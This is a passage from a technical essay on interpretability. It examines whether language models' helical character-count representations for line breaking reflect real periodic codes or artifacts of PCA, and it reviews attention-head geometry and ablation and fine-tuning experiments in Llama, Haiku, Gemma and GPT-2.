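where p is the count and n is the number of counts in the window. The curve starts at (a, b), dips to (0, −b) halfway along, and ends at (−a, b). It is a U shape, and it never closes. But the centre of the plot lies inside the U, so the angle keeps moving in one direction, through 180 degrees plus twice the angle whose tangent is b/a.

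PCA puts the larger component first, so b can't exceed a. If b equals a, the angle turns through 270 degrees in total, and a straight line fitted to it over 150 counts gives a period of 170. If b is half of a, as in a random walk, the angle turns through 233 degrees and the fitted period is 184. A closed loop completed once in 150 counts would give a period of 150.

The straight line also fits the open curve well, with an R² of 0.977 to 0.987. We'd therefore expect values like Llama's 0.983 and Qwen's 0.977 even from a curve with no period, so the good fit isn't evidence of steady rotation.

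The periods match less well. The three stronger models have periods of 154 to 155, closer to the closed loop's than to the open curve's. Yet Llama's curve doesn't close. At 1.94 degrees per step, it turns through only 289 degrees in 149 steps.

T-Tech may have used fewer than 150 counts for this measurement, though. The four percentages for steps in the main direction match 129, 127, 104 and 75 out of 130, and they can't all come from the 149 steps between 150 counts. This suggests a window of 131 counts, for which the predictions are lower.

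| Code | Period over 150 counts | Period over 131 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open curve, second component half as large | 184 | 161 |
| Open curve, components equally large | 170 | 148 |
| Closed loop | 150 | 131 |

With 131 counts, the periods reported for the three stronger models fall inside the range for the open curve. That range is fairly wide and the window size is inferred, so this shows only that an open curve could produce those periods.

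The average turn per step gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the size of the window. At Llama's average of 1.94 degrees, a full turn would take 186 counts, 20% more than the fitted period. The two figures would match if the rotation were steady, so the curve must turn faster in the middle of the window than at the ends. The gap is 18% to 26% in the open curve. Qwen's gap of 23% is within that range, and Gemma's 32% is outside it. But part of a real circle would also appear to speed up in the middle, because PCA measures angles from the average of the points, and when the points cover only part of a circle, their average isn't at its centre.

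The result from Todd and colleagues could count against the open curve. If they measured the angle over 150 counts and T-Tech over 131, the open curve predicts that their period should be about 15% longer than T-Tech's, around 177, but the two periods were the same. Taken at face value, this is a small test of the window's effect in a single model, and it favours a fixed period. However, Todd and colleagues fitted their helix probes to counts 20 to 150, which is also 131 counts, and may have measured the angle over that range too.

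Other smooth codes give other periods. Karkada and colleagues derived the exact waves for a code whose similarity decays exponentially along an open range. They rescale the range to run from −1 to 1, so the waves depend on how far similarity reaches as a fraction of the range. Fitting these waves with the same procedure gives a period of about 184 for 150 counts when similarity decays slowly, falling towards 150 when it decays very fast. A period of 155 is therefore possible over the full 150 counts. But fast decay spreads the variance over many components, while three components hold about 97% of it in Llama, so a fast-decaying code matches the model poorly.

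The formula also changes what the artifact view should predict. If the decay distance is a fixed number of characters, widening the window makes the decay faster relative to the range. Doubling the window would then make the period somewhat less than twice as long.

### Slow waves are common but not inevitable

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the activations at each token position in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 and found smooth, often spiral curves across the layers. They prove that a few slow cosines closely approximate the table of similarities between positions if that table is smooth enough. The cosines' wavelengths are fixed fractions of the sequence length, so longer sequences give longer wavelengths.

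In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7% of the similarity table, measured by squared coefficients. The pattern appeared in BLOOM even when the input was random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the test text. But it did depend on what the model had learned. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition problems written out in digits, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the similarity table, which was visibly broken up.

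The smoothness that produces slow waves comes from the model, so the analysis doesn't impose them on every transformer. But once a code is smooth, the wavelengths in the description depend on the range analysed, and they are weak evidence of whether the network itself repeats anything.

GPT-2's stored position vectors are an exception to this, because the number of loops differs between models that share the same range.

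### Lines of up to 300 characters

Todd and colleagues came closest to changing the range of counts analysed within one model. They measured how much of the variance of individual tokens an ideal helix with a period of 155 could explain in the helix frame, whose three directions come from probes. In the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, the ideal helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 and 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

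A code that repeats every 155 characters would make almost another full turn between 150 and 300 characters. The curve in this frame didn't make a second turn, either before or after fine-tuning. The version trained on line breaks reached 19% over the longer range, and a version trained to match the ideal helix reached 34%, down from 93% on the shorter range. Both had trained only on lines of up to 150 characters.

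The probes are a serious confound in what otherwise looks like good evidence against a fixed period. Todd and colleagues fitted them to counts from 20 to 150, in text wrapped at 150, which covers less than one full turn of the helix. Over that range, a regression can approximate the sine and cosine using any directions along which the activations curve in roughly the right way, and the projections onto those directions need not repeat at higher counts. If Llama has a genuine circle, the probes may have found only an approximation to it that breaks down beyond 150, and the second turn could take place in dimensions the probes don't span.

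Llama may also be worse at keeping count on such long lines. Its errors in placing line breaks grow with line width, and Todd and colleagues suggest that the geometry is most distorted for values that are rare in the training data. A code that was periodic up to 150 could deteriorate beyond that point.

A third possibility is that the code is regular on a logarithmic scale, with the curve turning by the same amount each time the count plus ten grows by a fixed percentage. If such a curve turned through 252 degrees between 20 and 150, it would turn only another 100 degrees by 300. With a constant period of 155 characters, it would turn another 348. The missing second turn is therefore evidence against a period that is constant in characters, but a code whose waves get longer along the line could produce the same result.

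### Several wavelengths in Haiku

The count features in Haiku are direct evidence of such stretching, because they respond to wider and wider ranges as the count rises. If the curve has waves, they should also get longer towards the end of a line, so no single wavelength would describe them.

Even so, ordinary sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components. Gurnee and colleagues consider this quite close, given that the waves leave out the stretching.

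We can judge that figure by comparing it with the result for a random walk, which has no repeating pattern. If we describe the walk's centred points with waves that complete whole cycles over the range, two waves capture 61% of the variance, compared with 76% for two principal components. Six waves capture 83%, compared with 91% for six components. The gap never exceeds about 15 percentage points. Waves describe the random walk nearly as well as they describe Haiku's curve, so Haiku's result is weak evidence that the model uses waves of any particular length.

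The count features are easier to interpret here because they don't depend on PCA. The features that T-Tech found in Llama-3.1-8B are also mostly bumps, with peaks spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 149. One peaks near 62 characters. If it responded only to position on a circle with a period of 155, it should become active again near 217. Nobody seems to have checked this, though the test would need only some longer lines and the public feature dictionary that T-Tech used. A single feature might fail to repeat because it also responds to the helix's straight axis, so checking all the strongest count features would be better.

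### Refitting PCA on several windows

One can test this by running PCA separately on several ranges of counts in one model and seeing whether the period changes. No published study of a count curve seems to have done this. The choice of ranges matters, because a short range gives nearly the same result whether or not the period belongs to the model.

The table shows what the fitted period would be for a plain circle that repeats every 155 counts and for the open curve.

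| Counts in the window | Circle with a period of 155 | Open curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 94 | 85–92 |
| 150 | 153 | 170–184 |
| 300 | 155 | 340–368 |

A window of 75 counts contains less than half of the circle. The average of the points then lies far from the circle's centre, so the angle measured from that average changes much too fast. Shortening the window from 150 to 75 counts would reduce the measured period from 153 to 94, and a researcher might conclude that the analysis had created the period even though the circle was real. With a window of 300 counts, the periods expected from a real circle and from an artifact of the analysis differ by a factor of more than two.

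If the curve is a helix, its straight axis gets longer with the window. Over 300 counts, that axis could become the first principal component, and the first two components would no longer show the circle. Fitting a helix with an adjustable period to the first three or four components would be safer, as would skipping PCA and measuring the distance at which similarity between complete vectors is lowest. If training fixed the ripples, that distance should stay about the same as the window grows, apart from small shifts due to centring. On a stretched scale, the distance would depend on the starting count, so the comparison should use the same starting counts in every window.

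The model also has to be able to count over the longer range. Llama has difficulty with wide lines, so this is a problem for character counts, but GPT-2's position vectors cover 1,024 positions and need no averaging. Refitting PCA to the first 256, 512 and 1,024 of them would be an easy first test, though a result for positions wouldn't show that character counts behave the same way.

### A period that stretches for a real reason

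The period could scale with the length of the range analysed without being an artifact, if the model represents its progress as a fraction of the whole. *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (Rufail, Huang and colleagues) reports such a curve in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. As a model works through a problem step by step, its activations make exactly one revolution over the whole chain of reasoning.

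One revolution per chain is close to what PCA would give for any smooth path, so the shape alone proves little. But Rufail and colleagues could control the length of the answer by moving the activations along the helix faster or slower, and removing the attention heads most responsible for the slow wave made the answers longer. So a wave may still affect what the network does even if its wavelength depends on the length of the chain.

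In line breaking, the equivalent would be a code for the fraction of the line already used. Such a code would make the period match the line width, as T-Tech found. Their data can't separate this from the effect of the window, because every line had the same width and the window covered most or all of it. A simple test would be to wrap the same texts at 80 and at 150 characters, and check whether the mean vector for 40 characters in the narrow text is closer to the wide text's vector for 40 characters or for 75.

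Haiku seems to represent mainly the absolute count, since its count features are active over the same character ranges in text of many widths. Line width also has some influence. In another feature dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues examined, three features cover roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One is active at all widths, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

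### Bending without repeating

Even if the period depends entirely on the window, the count curve could still be curved. PCA rotates the data and drops components, and neither step can bend a straight line. If Llama's mean vectors lay on a straight line, only one component would have any variance, and their angle in the plot could take only two values, 180 degrees apart. Instead, the angle changes smoothly through at least 250 degrees, so the curve of averages must bend in the full residual stream.

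A fixed period is a stronger claim because it would mean that the code works like a clock, in which adding ten characters is the same rotation anywhere on the line. T-Tech makes this comparison when it introduces its measurements, citing work on models that add numbers with circular codes. A curve that bends once and never repeats could still help a model tell counts apart without working like a clock.

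The compression account doesn't require a single wavelength either. It allows several, which may be related to the widths of common text. It does require that the waves not change after training, so that the same two counts have the same similarity whether a researcher analyses them alongside 100 others or 300.

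## Whether attention heads read the ripple directions

The wavelengths researchers measure depend partly on the range of counts they analyse. An attention head's weights don't depend on that range, so they can show whether the network uses the ripple directions.

### How a head scores a pair of tokens

A head multiplies the current token's residual-stream vector x by a learned matrix W_Q, which gives a short vector called a query. It multiplies the vector y of each token it can attend to by a second matrix, W_K, which gives a key. In the smallest GPT-2, queries and keys have 64 coordinates each. The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant:

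s(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates in a query. The two matrices together are the QK map. A step called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the head's attention to all the tokens adds up to 1.

The network computes these scores from complete residual-stream vectors, after rescaling them to a standard length. It doesn't average by count or use PCA, so an oscillation in the scores can't be an artifact of projection. But researchers often approximate the scores by passing mean activations or probe vectors through the two matrices, which brings back some of the problems with averages and probes.

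The formula also shows why a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to whether a head reads it. W_Q can greatly amplify a direction with 1% of the variance and map one with 60% to zero.

### Boundary heads

Haiku has features on line-break tokens that represent the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues found the heads that use this information by tracing which pairs of features contributed most to the attention scores in their aluminum example. The top feature on the key side was active when the previous line had 40 to 60 characters, and the top feature on the query side was active at character counts of 35 to 50.

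They then trained 150 probes for line width, like those for the character count, and compared the two sets. In the residual stream, the probe for a count of i was most similar to the probe for a width of i, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After they passed the count probes through a boundary head's W_Q and the width probes through its W_K, the highest similarities were close to 1, and the best match for a count was a slightly larger width. A different head in the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no pattern.

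The boundary head's matrices align two nearly unrelated curves and shift one along the other. The head attends to the previous line break when the count is a little below the line width, whatever that width is. The control with a random head makes it unlikely that an arbitrary pair of matrices would produce such a match. But a similarity near 1 doesn't show that the head reads many directions. If it read only two, the vectors would lie in a plane, where it is easy to find a width whose vector points the same way as a given count's.

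Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, in sets of about three at several layers. One head is not enough because its output is nearly one-dimensional and varies mainly with how much attention the line break gets. That attention rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches, so the same output can occur at two places. For example, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs forms an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, from which later layers can read the number of characters remaining.

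The offsets differ in direction. Gurnee and colleagues show one head that matches counts with equal widths, one that matches them with larger widths, and one that matches them with smaller widths. The third head's score would peak only after the line was too long, so within a line it should keep rising.

### Why waves are easy to shift

Shifting a curve along itself is simple if its coordinates come in pairs of sines and cosines. Take a pair that completes one cycle in 150 characters, so that each character is worth 2.4 degrees. For a count of 42, the cosine is −0.187 and the sine is 0.982. To move the count forward by five characters, the head has to rotate this pair by 12 degrees:

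new cosine = 0.978 × cosine − 0.208 × sine

new sine = 0.208 × cosine + 0.978 × sine

This gives −0.388 and 0.922, which are the coordinates for 47. The same four numbers turn the coordinates for 100 (−0.5 and −0.866) into those for 105 (−0.309 and −0.951). If line widths lie on the same circle, the score for count i and width k is proportional to

cos(2.4° × (i + 5 − k)),

which is highest when the count is five below the width, whatever the width is.

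Shifting a curve with several pairs rotates each pair by a different angle. A shift of five characters turns a two-cycle pair by 24 degrees and a three-cycle pair by 36 degrees. One matrix can perform all of these rotations because it can act on each pair separately.

Gurnee and colleagues show that the truncated circle from the ringing derivation has this property. In the full 150 dimensions, shifting every coordinate by one place turns each count's vector into the next count's vector. The shift turns a wave into a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so truncation preserves it as long as each sine-cosine pair is kept or dropped together. For curves that bend arbitrarily, like those in the particle simulation, there is generally no single matrix that moves every point to the next.

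Haiku's boundary heads are thus evidence against an arbitrary tangle of points. They are weaker evidence for paired waves, because a smooth open curve can nearly have the same property. A random walk's components include only one wave of each frequency, cos(πkt/n), with no matching sine. But over a limited range, a mixture of the other cosines and a constant can reproduce most of the missing sine. For the top six components of a 150-step walk, the best matrix plus a constant reproduces about 93% of the movement in a five-step shift. The error is mainly in the fastest wave.

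Because Haiku's curve is stretched, a fixed rotation would shift large counts further than small ones. For example, if the curve turns by equal amounts whenever the count plus ten grows by a fixed percentage, a rotation that moves 40 to 45 would move 140 to 155, tripling the head's offset. Gurnee and colleagues mark the best match in every row of their similarity plots and summarise these matches as an average offset for each head. The same plots could show whether the offset grows with line width or whether the head corrects for the stretching.

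### A peak without ripples

A head can also produce a peak at the right place for every line width using a curve that bends only once. Suppose one direction in the residual stream holds the count i and another holds its square, and the line break likewise has its width k and the square of that. With a desired offset of ε characters, the head could compute

−(i − k + ε)² = 2i(k − ε) − i² − (k − ε)².

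The QK map can compute the sum because each term on the right is a number from the current token multiplied by a number from the line break, where either number can be a constant. The residual stream's large common part can supply the constants. For a width of 50 and an offset of 5, the score has a single peak of 0 at 45 characters and falls away without ringing, to −9 at 42 and −225 at 30.

This weakens the inference from boundary heads to ripples. Gurnee and colleagues are right that multiplying a one-dimensional count by a one-dimensional width gives no peak, but a single bend in the curve is enough to produce one. The ripples could add accuracy by keeping neighbouring counts further apart. Larger weights can't do this because they amplify noise along with the signal.

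The scores do contain a clue that the heads read more than one bend. For a fixed line width, the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the count curve. Suppose the head used only the first two components of a smooth open curve, which make half a cycle and a full cycle. With θ standing for πi/150, its score would be

a cos θ + b cos 2θ,

and its slope would be proportional to −sin θ (a + 4b cos θ). The expression in brackets can equal zero at most once between the two ends of the range. The score can therefore turn only once: it can rise to a peak and fall, but it can't then rise again.

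Gurnee and colleagues report ringing in the inner products between counts and widths after the boundary head's QK map. On a curve of roughly this shape, ringing requires a contribution from the third or later components, which are ripple directions. I take this as moderately good evidence that the boundary heads' matrices preserve the ripple directions. The main weakness is that the inner products come from probe vectors, and training the classifier may exaggerate their fast waves.

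### What softmax does to the side bands

Some effects of the ripples that get through aren't useful, because the side bands raise the score at counts where the line is far from full. Gurnee and colleagues treat the side bands as interference and say the model can withstand it because of softmax.

All the lines in a wrapped text have about the same width, so softmax usually divides attention between the earlier line breaks and all the other tokens, rather than between correct and incorrect line widths. Whether a side band does harm therefore depends on how high the other tokens score.

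For illustration, the truncated band in five dimensions has a similarity of 1 at the peak and 0.19 at the top of the second rise. Multiplying by ten gives attention scores of 10 and 1.9. If the only other token always scores 5, a line break gets 99% of the attention at the peak, 4% at the second rise, and 0.7% where the similarity is zero. So the side band increases unwanted attention several times, but the amount is still small. If the other token scored only 2, the line break would get almost half of the attention at the second rise.

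Even when softmax makes the side bands harmless, the ripples still matter, because the waves that produce the side bands also narrow the main peak.

### Countdown heads in Llama

Dunefsky and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct while studying a different task, in which the model had to write a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 send substantial output from the part of the prompt that gives the length. Head 28's output is largest fairly early in the sentence, head 24's starts to grow around the middle, and head 30's peaks at the end. Their combined output is highest just before the sentence reaches its target length.

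To examine the geometry, the researchers used prompts with random strings of equal length, from 5 to 49 characters. They took keys from the mark that closes the second string and queries from every position in the third. In this model, each group of eight heads shares one set of keys. The three countdown heads are all in the same group, so the differences between their offsets must come from their queries.

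The keys form one curve and the queries another. In heads 24 and 30, the key for a given length is most similar to the query at a position about equal to that length. In head 28, it is most similar to the query at an earlier position, which agrees with the head's early output. Similarity falls on either side of the best match, then rises slightly towards the corners of the table, where short lengths are paired with late positions and long lengths with early ones.

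This resembles the ringing in Haiku, but Dunefsky and colleagues subtracted the average key and the average query before computing the cosines, and centring can produce a rise like this even when the original similarity never rises with distance. Suppose 45 lengths have matching keys and queries, and their similarity falls in a straight line to zero at 15 steps and stays there. After centring, the cosine between the shortest length and one in the middle of the range is −0.28, while the cosine between the shortest and the longest is −0.06. The similarity seems to recover only because vectors near the ends of the range have fewer close neighbours, so centring lowers their similarities less.

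A rise that ended clearly above zero would be much harder to explain this way. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the rise as slight and give no number for it in the text. The countdown heads are good evidence that a second model matches a position curve with a length curve, but they add little evidence that heads read ripples.

### Twist scores

Bassi and Tomar tried to measure such transformations for other ordered quantities. For each head, they passed the mean activations through W_Q and calculated a twist score, which is 1 minus the correlation between the distances separating the means before W_Q and those after it. A high score means the head changes which values are close together. Their ordinality score measures how well the values keep their order along the first principal component of the queries.

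| Quantity | Highest twist, Gemma-2-2B | Highest twist, Gemma-2-9B | Highest twist, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Number size | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The strongly twisting heads in Qwen3-4B preserve the order of indentation levels, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, but not the order of number sizes, where the correlations are at most 0.23. Strong twisting is therefore not evidence that a head processes a quantity in an orderly way.

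Despite its name, the twist score doesn't detect boundary heads sliding a curve along itself. Sliding leaves the distances between the curve's points unchanged, so a head that did it perfectly would have a twist score of 0. These scores also can't measure an offset between queries and keys, because they use only queries.

Rank correlation wouldn't identify a head that reads ripples. If a head amplified a full-cycle wave until it became the first component of the queries, the two ends of the range would have the same value on that component. The rank correlation would drop to about zero, and the head would look disorderly even though it had read a regular wave. For number size, a low correlation more likely reflects real disorder, because the averages had no clear order before they reached the heads.

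The high values in Qwen3-4B may instead come from a single direction that seems to dominate the means in some of its layers. Any head that did not read this direction would get a high twist score, even if it left the rest of the representation unchanged.

### How GPT-2's heads use position

GPT-2's stored position vectors, which form a helix, let us examine the scores more directly because they need no averaging. A commenter on *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested that this shape lets a head use one rotation to attend a fixed number of tokens back from any position. The first layer roughly fits this suggestion. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) isolates the part of each head's attention that comes from position and finds that it depends mostly on the distance between two tokens, not on where they occur in the text. Some of these heads favour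 nearby tokens, others attend broadly but slowly decline with distance, and the rest attend about equally to everything.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits each first-layer attention score exactly into six terms. This is possible because each vector entering that layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, divided by a scaling factor. Four terms pair the token or position part of one vector with the token or position part of the other. The remaining two come from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries, which gives every token and every position a score of its own.

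In the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues examine most closely, the term for position alone rises steadily with position. The term that compares two positions undulates, but is also high near the current token. When they added the two terms for position 500 and applied softmax, attention concentrated on nearby tokens and the undulation almost disappeared.

This supports the claim that softmax makes heads robust to ringing, with scores computed directly from the model's weights. But when Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the head's attention changed, the term comparing positions was among those with a relatively large effect. The part of the wave close to the current token can affect attention substantially, even though its distant crests have almost no influence.

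Heads in later layers that attend to the previous token get their precise position information from somewhere other than GPT-2's stored position vectors. Averaging those vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens have the same vector, leaves the attention patterns of the main previous-token heads almost unchanged. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, early heads that spread their attention evenly over those tokens produce outputs that vary with position. By layer 2, these outputs have turned the original helix into a different one in nearly the same three dimensions.

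Near the current token, the scores of a previous-token head in layer 2 increase with position, rather than forming a peak on that helix. The head can't attend to later tokens, and it gives a lower score to tokens that match the current one, so the token just before the current one scores highest. On a circle, a head can produce such a slope by rotating the query a quarter turn from the current position. It could produce the same slope from a straight direction without any rotation, so these heads don't show that the curved part of the helix is necessary. The averaging experiment doesn't test this either, because averaging over ten positions removes fine detail but barely affects waves that span hundreds of tokens.

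An attention pattern with a fixed offset may not involve position vectors. Induction heads, for example, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When Song and Zhong split the attention scores of such heads into position and content components, the match between contents determined where the heads attended.

### Splitting a boundary head's score

A more decisive test would apply the same kind of decomposition to the count curve. After the network rescales the residual stream, a head's score is a sum over directions in the current token's vector. Researchers could take real queries at each count and real keys at the line breaks, and calculate how much each component of the count curve contributes to the score. They could then subtract the contributions of the ripple directions and measure how much the head's preferred offset and peak width change.

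For example, a code might have three equal pairs of waves that complete one, two and three cycles in 150 characters. If a head shifts the whole curve by five characters, the score from all three pairs peaks when five characters remain and falls to half its height 12 characters from the peak. With only the slowest pair, the peak stays at five, but the score takes 25 characters to fall by half. The ripples in such a head sharpen the peak without changing the offset.

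Removing the faster pairs could also change the offset. If the head rotated all three pairs by 12 degrees, instead of by 12, 24 and 36, its full score would peak at about two characters remaining, and removing the faster pairs would move the peak to five. If neither the offset nor the sharpness changed, the head would be reading the count from the slow directions alone, without using the ripples.

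The test should remove the sine and cosine of each pair together, because a rotation mixes them, and removing only one would distort the shift and exaggerate the importance of the ripples. The scaling factor should keep its original value, since otherwise removing any direction would change all the scores. The analysis should include the scores of competing tokens, because a narrower peak matters only if it changes the head's attention. Researchers should also look at all the boundary heads in a set together. Several blunt peaks with different offsets can locate the end of a line quite precisely, so sharpness in one head may add little to the combined estimate.

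Nobody seems to have published this test for a count curve. Kamoda and colleagues come closest, but they remove the whole comparison between positions without separating its slow waves from its fast ones. Todd and colleagues train Llama-3.1-8B's count representation towards an ideal helix and measure the effect on the model's line breaks. This is evidence about the model's output, but it doesn't isolate a head's scores.

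The countdown heads would be a good place to start, because the weights of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are public and the three heads share their keys. Llama models rotate every query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position in the text. The calculation would also have to include this rotation, because a head's preferred offset may come partly from it and only partly from the curve.

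## Whether changing these directions changes what the model writes

An attention head can read the ripple directions without affecting the text, because later layers may not use the head's output. Researchers test whether the count curve affects the text by changing the activations and checking where the model breaks lines.

In both Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the main directions of the curve badly damages line breaking. This rules out the version of the inheritance view in which the model doesn't use the curve at all. The experiments don't show whether the ripples contribute, because they remove the slow and fast parts of the curve together.

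### Substituting one count for another in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the directions at a single early layer, by setting the activations' coordinates along the top principal components of the count means to zero. Haiku's loss on next-token prediction rose a lot only where the next token was a line break. This suggests that the model uses these directions mainly to predict line breaks, since deleting directions it also used for other purposes would have harmed other predictions too.

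For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions, which is a weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, like Llama-3.1-8B's, three random directions hold on average 3/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.07%. Deleting them removes almost nothing, so it's unsurprising that the model's behavior doesn't change. A fairer control would delete directions unrelated to the count but along which the activations vary just as much.

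Their second experiment was more precise. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the mean activation for the true count, 42, and added the mean for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this at three adjacent early layers for the last word, "called". They made a matching change to "also", the word before it, to keep its count six characters lower. The model's choice changed with the substituted count. Replacing only the part of the mean in the six-dimensional count subspace was enough to change the choice.

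This result is evidence against a narrow, unpacked band, but not against a wide, smooth one. Suppose Haiku stored the count as the ten-step band on a circle of 150, spread over many dimensions. The top six components would hold 40% of the variance but only about 1.5% of the squared distance between neighbouring counts. After a six-dimensional substitution, the other 60% of the variance, in the dimensions that PCA leaves out, would still match a count of 42, so the model should have kept behaving roughly as if the count were 42.

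A successful substitution also doesn't show that the ripples matter. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both experiments on Haiku's representation of the characters remaining in the line, which needs only two dimensions and so has little room for ripples. Deleting it again hurt mainly the prediction of line breaks, and substituting another value again changed the model's choice.

The researchers also disturbed the count without editing any activations. In records of code changes, the string "@@" can mark a place where a line count should restart, and some of Haiku's counting heads attend to it instead of to the previous line break. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 without it. Of 180 two-character strings, most had moderate effects and a few, mainly code delimiters, had large ones. Strings that drew more of the heads'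 attention away from the previous line break also tended to reduce the probability more. This method avoids feeding the model unnatural vectors, but it presumably shifts the whole count estimate, so it can't isolate the ripples either.

### Deleting the curve in Llama

Todd and colleagues measured the damage in characters. For each line, they took the first line break the model predicted and calculated how much room would have been left after the next word. At a width of 150, deleting the top three components of the count means at layer 5 raised Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions had no effect. Setting the three coordinates to their averages instead of zero gave very similar results, so the damage doesn't come from shifting every activation by the same amount.

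Two of the three components rotate with the count and the other rises almost steadily, so this deletion removes both a slow wave and a nearly straight axis. Todd and colleagues also deleted the top six components, and the error again rose sharply. Comparing the two deletions is the closest these studies come to testing the faster ripples, but it's a poor test because, in Llama, the fourth to sixth components hold only about 1% of the variance of the means. They are also deleted only along with the first three, whose removal already takes away most of the model's count.

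Deleting the helix frame, by contrast, did little harm within the usual range of widths. The model may still need the helix, because the frame consists of probe directions, and a probe's direction can be quite different from the direction in which the count moves the activations. A regression is fitted to predict the count well, so its weights tilt away from directions with a lot of unrelated variation. Suppose the count moves the activations along a direction u, and the probe's direction is at 70 degrees to u. The probe may still read the count accurately, but deleting its direction removes only cos² 70°, or 12%, of the count's variance along u, which leaves 88% for later layers to use.

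The principal components of the means follow u itself, which could explain why deleting them does so much more harm than deleting the helix frame. Researchers could check this by training new probes after deleting it. If the new probes predict the count nearly as well as the old ones, the deletion left most of the information about the count in place.

### Patching in a cleaner helix

Todd and colleagues also took each token's three helix coordinates from one of two fine-tuned versions of Llama, one trained on line breaks and the other on the shape of the helix, and put them into the original model. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 characters to 12.9 with coordinates from either version.

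Again, this could mean that the shape of the helix hardly matters, or that later layers don't read the probe directions. Todd and colleagues tried the same kind of patch on questions about months, where Feucht and colleagues had already traced Llama's addition to neurons that use waves. Accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%. Since the patch did almost nothing in a task where the model does use waves, its failure in line breaking doesn't show that the waves are unused there.

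They then looked for the improvement elsewhere by patching in the directions in which the original and helix-trained models differed most. At layer 5, patching the top 16 raised the error to 16.1 characters, and patching the top 64 left it close to its unpatched level. Patching 1,024 directions lowered it to 9.3, about two-thirds of the way to the helix-trained model's 7.3. Between layers 14 and 20, 64 directions were enough to reach about 9.3. So the training had changed far more than three coordinates at layer 5, and later layers condensed those scattered changes into fewer directions.

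### Training the model towards a shape

The helix-trained model received no feedback on its line breaks during training. Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to layers 0 to 5 and set a target point on an ideal helix for each count. Training moved the average activation for each count, measured with the three probes, towards its target and roughly halved the spread of individual tokens around those averages. The team then tried other targets.

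| Target of training | Directions trained | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 13.5 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary fine-tuning) | none specified | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | helix frame | 7.3 |
| The count, by plain regression | straight axis | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | sine and cosine | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | straight axis | 8.4 |
| Model's own curve, enlarged | helix frame | 9.0 |
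| Model's own curve, enlarged | top three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | top three principal components | 13.2 |

Plain regression has no wave in its target, yet it achieves 90% of the helix's improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the early layers compute a more accurate count.

The evenly spaced line is a better comparison for the oscillating part, because it was trained the same way as the helix except without the sine and cosine. The error was 8.4 characters with the line and 7.3 with the helix, so adding the waves reduced it by 1.1 characters, a modest share of the total improvement of 6.2. Leaving out the term that controls spread raised the helix's error to 7.8, so that detail of the training method mattered about half as much as the waves.

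The circle without the straight axis did about as well as the line. Its fitted period of 155 characters is longer than the training range, so each count has its own point on the circle, and the circle contains the same information as the line. The result therefore does not show that the oscillation can replace the steadily rising part. Between 1 and 150, the sine changes direction only twice and the cosine only once. This is about the slowest wave that could count as a ripple, and none of the targets contained anything faster.

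Training towards a helix in three random directions still produced nearly half of the improvement, although there is no particular reason for the later layers to use those directions. Placing each token correctly on the helix requires the early layers to compute the count more accurately, and the more accurate count presumably spreads into directions that the later layers do use. This effect could be present in every comparison in the table, so a target may improve line breaks because the later layers can use its shape better, or only because training towards it makes the early layers count more accurately.

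Oddly, forcing an ideal helix into the top three principal components hardly helped, leaving an error of 13.2 characters, although deleting these directions hurts most. Enlarging the model's own curve in the same directions reduced the error to 9.6, and enlarging it further reduced it to 7.8. The later layers may rely on the curve's actual shape, including its uneven spacing, which a regular helix doesn't reproduce. The training settings may also have suited the helix target badly, and the experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

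In the months task, where the model computes with fast waves, training towards ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Evenly spaced lines raised it to only 60.5%, and circles in random directions lowered it to 28.4%. The advantage of circles over lines was about a third of the total improvement, compared with less than a fifth for the waves in line breaking. This comparison is rough because the two tasks have different scales, but it fits a line-breaking mechanism that relies mainly on a steady count and gets some help from a slow wave.

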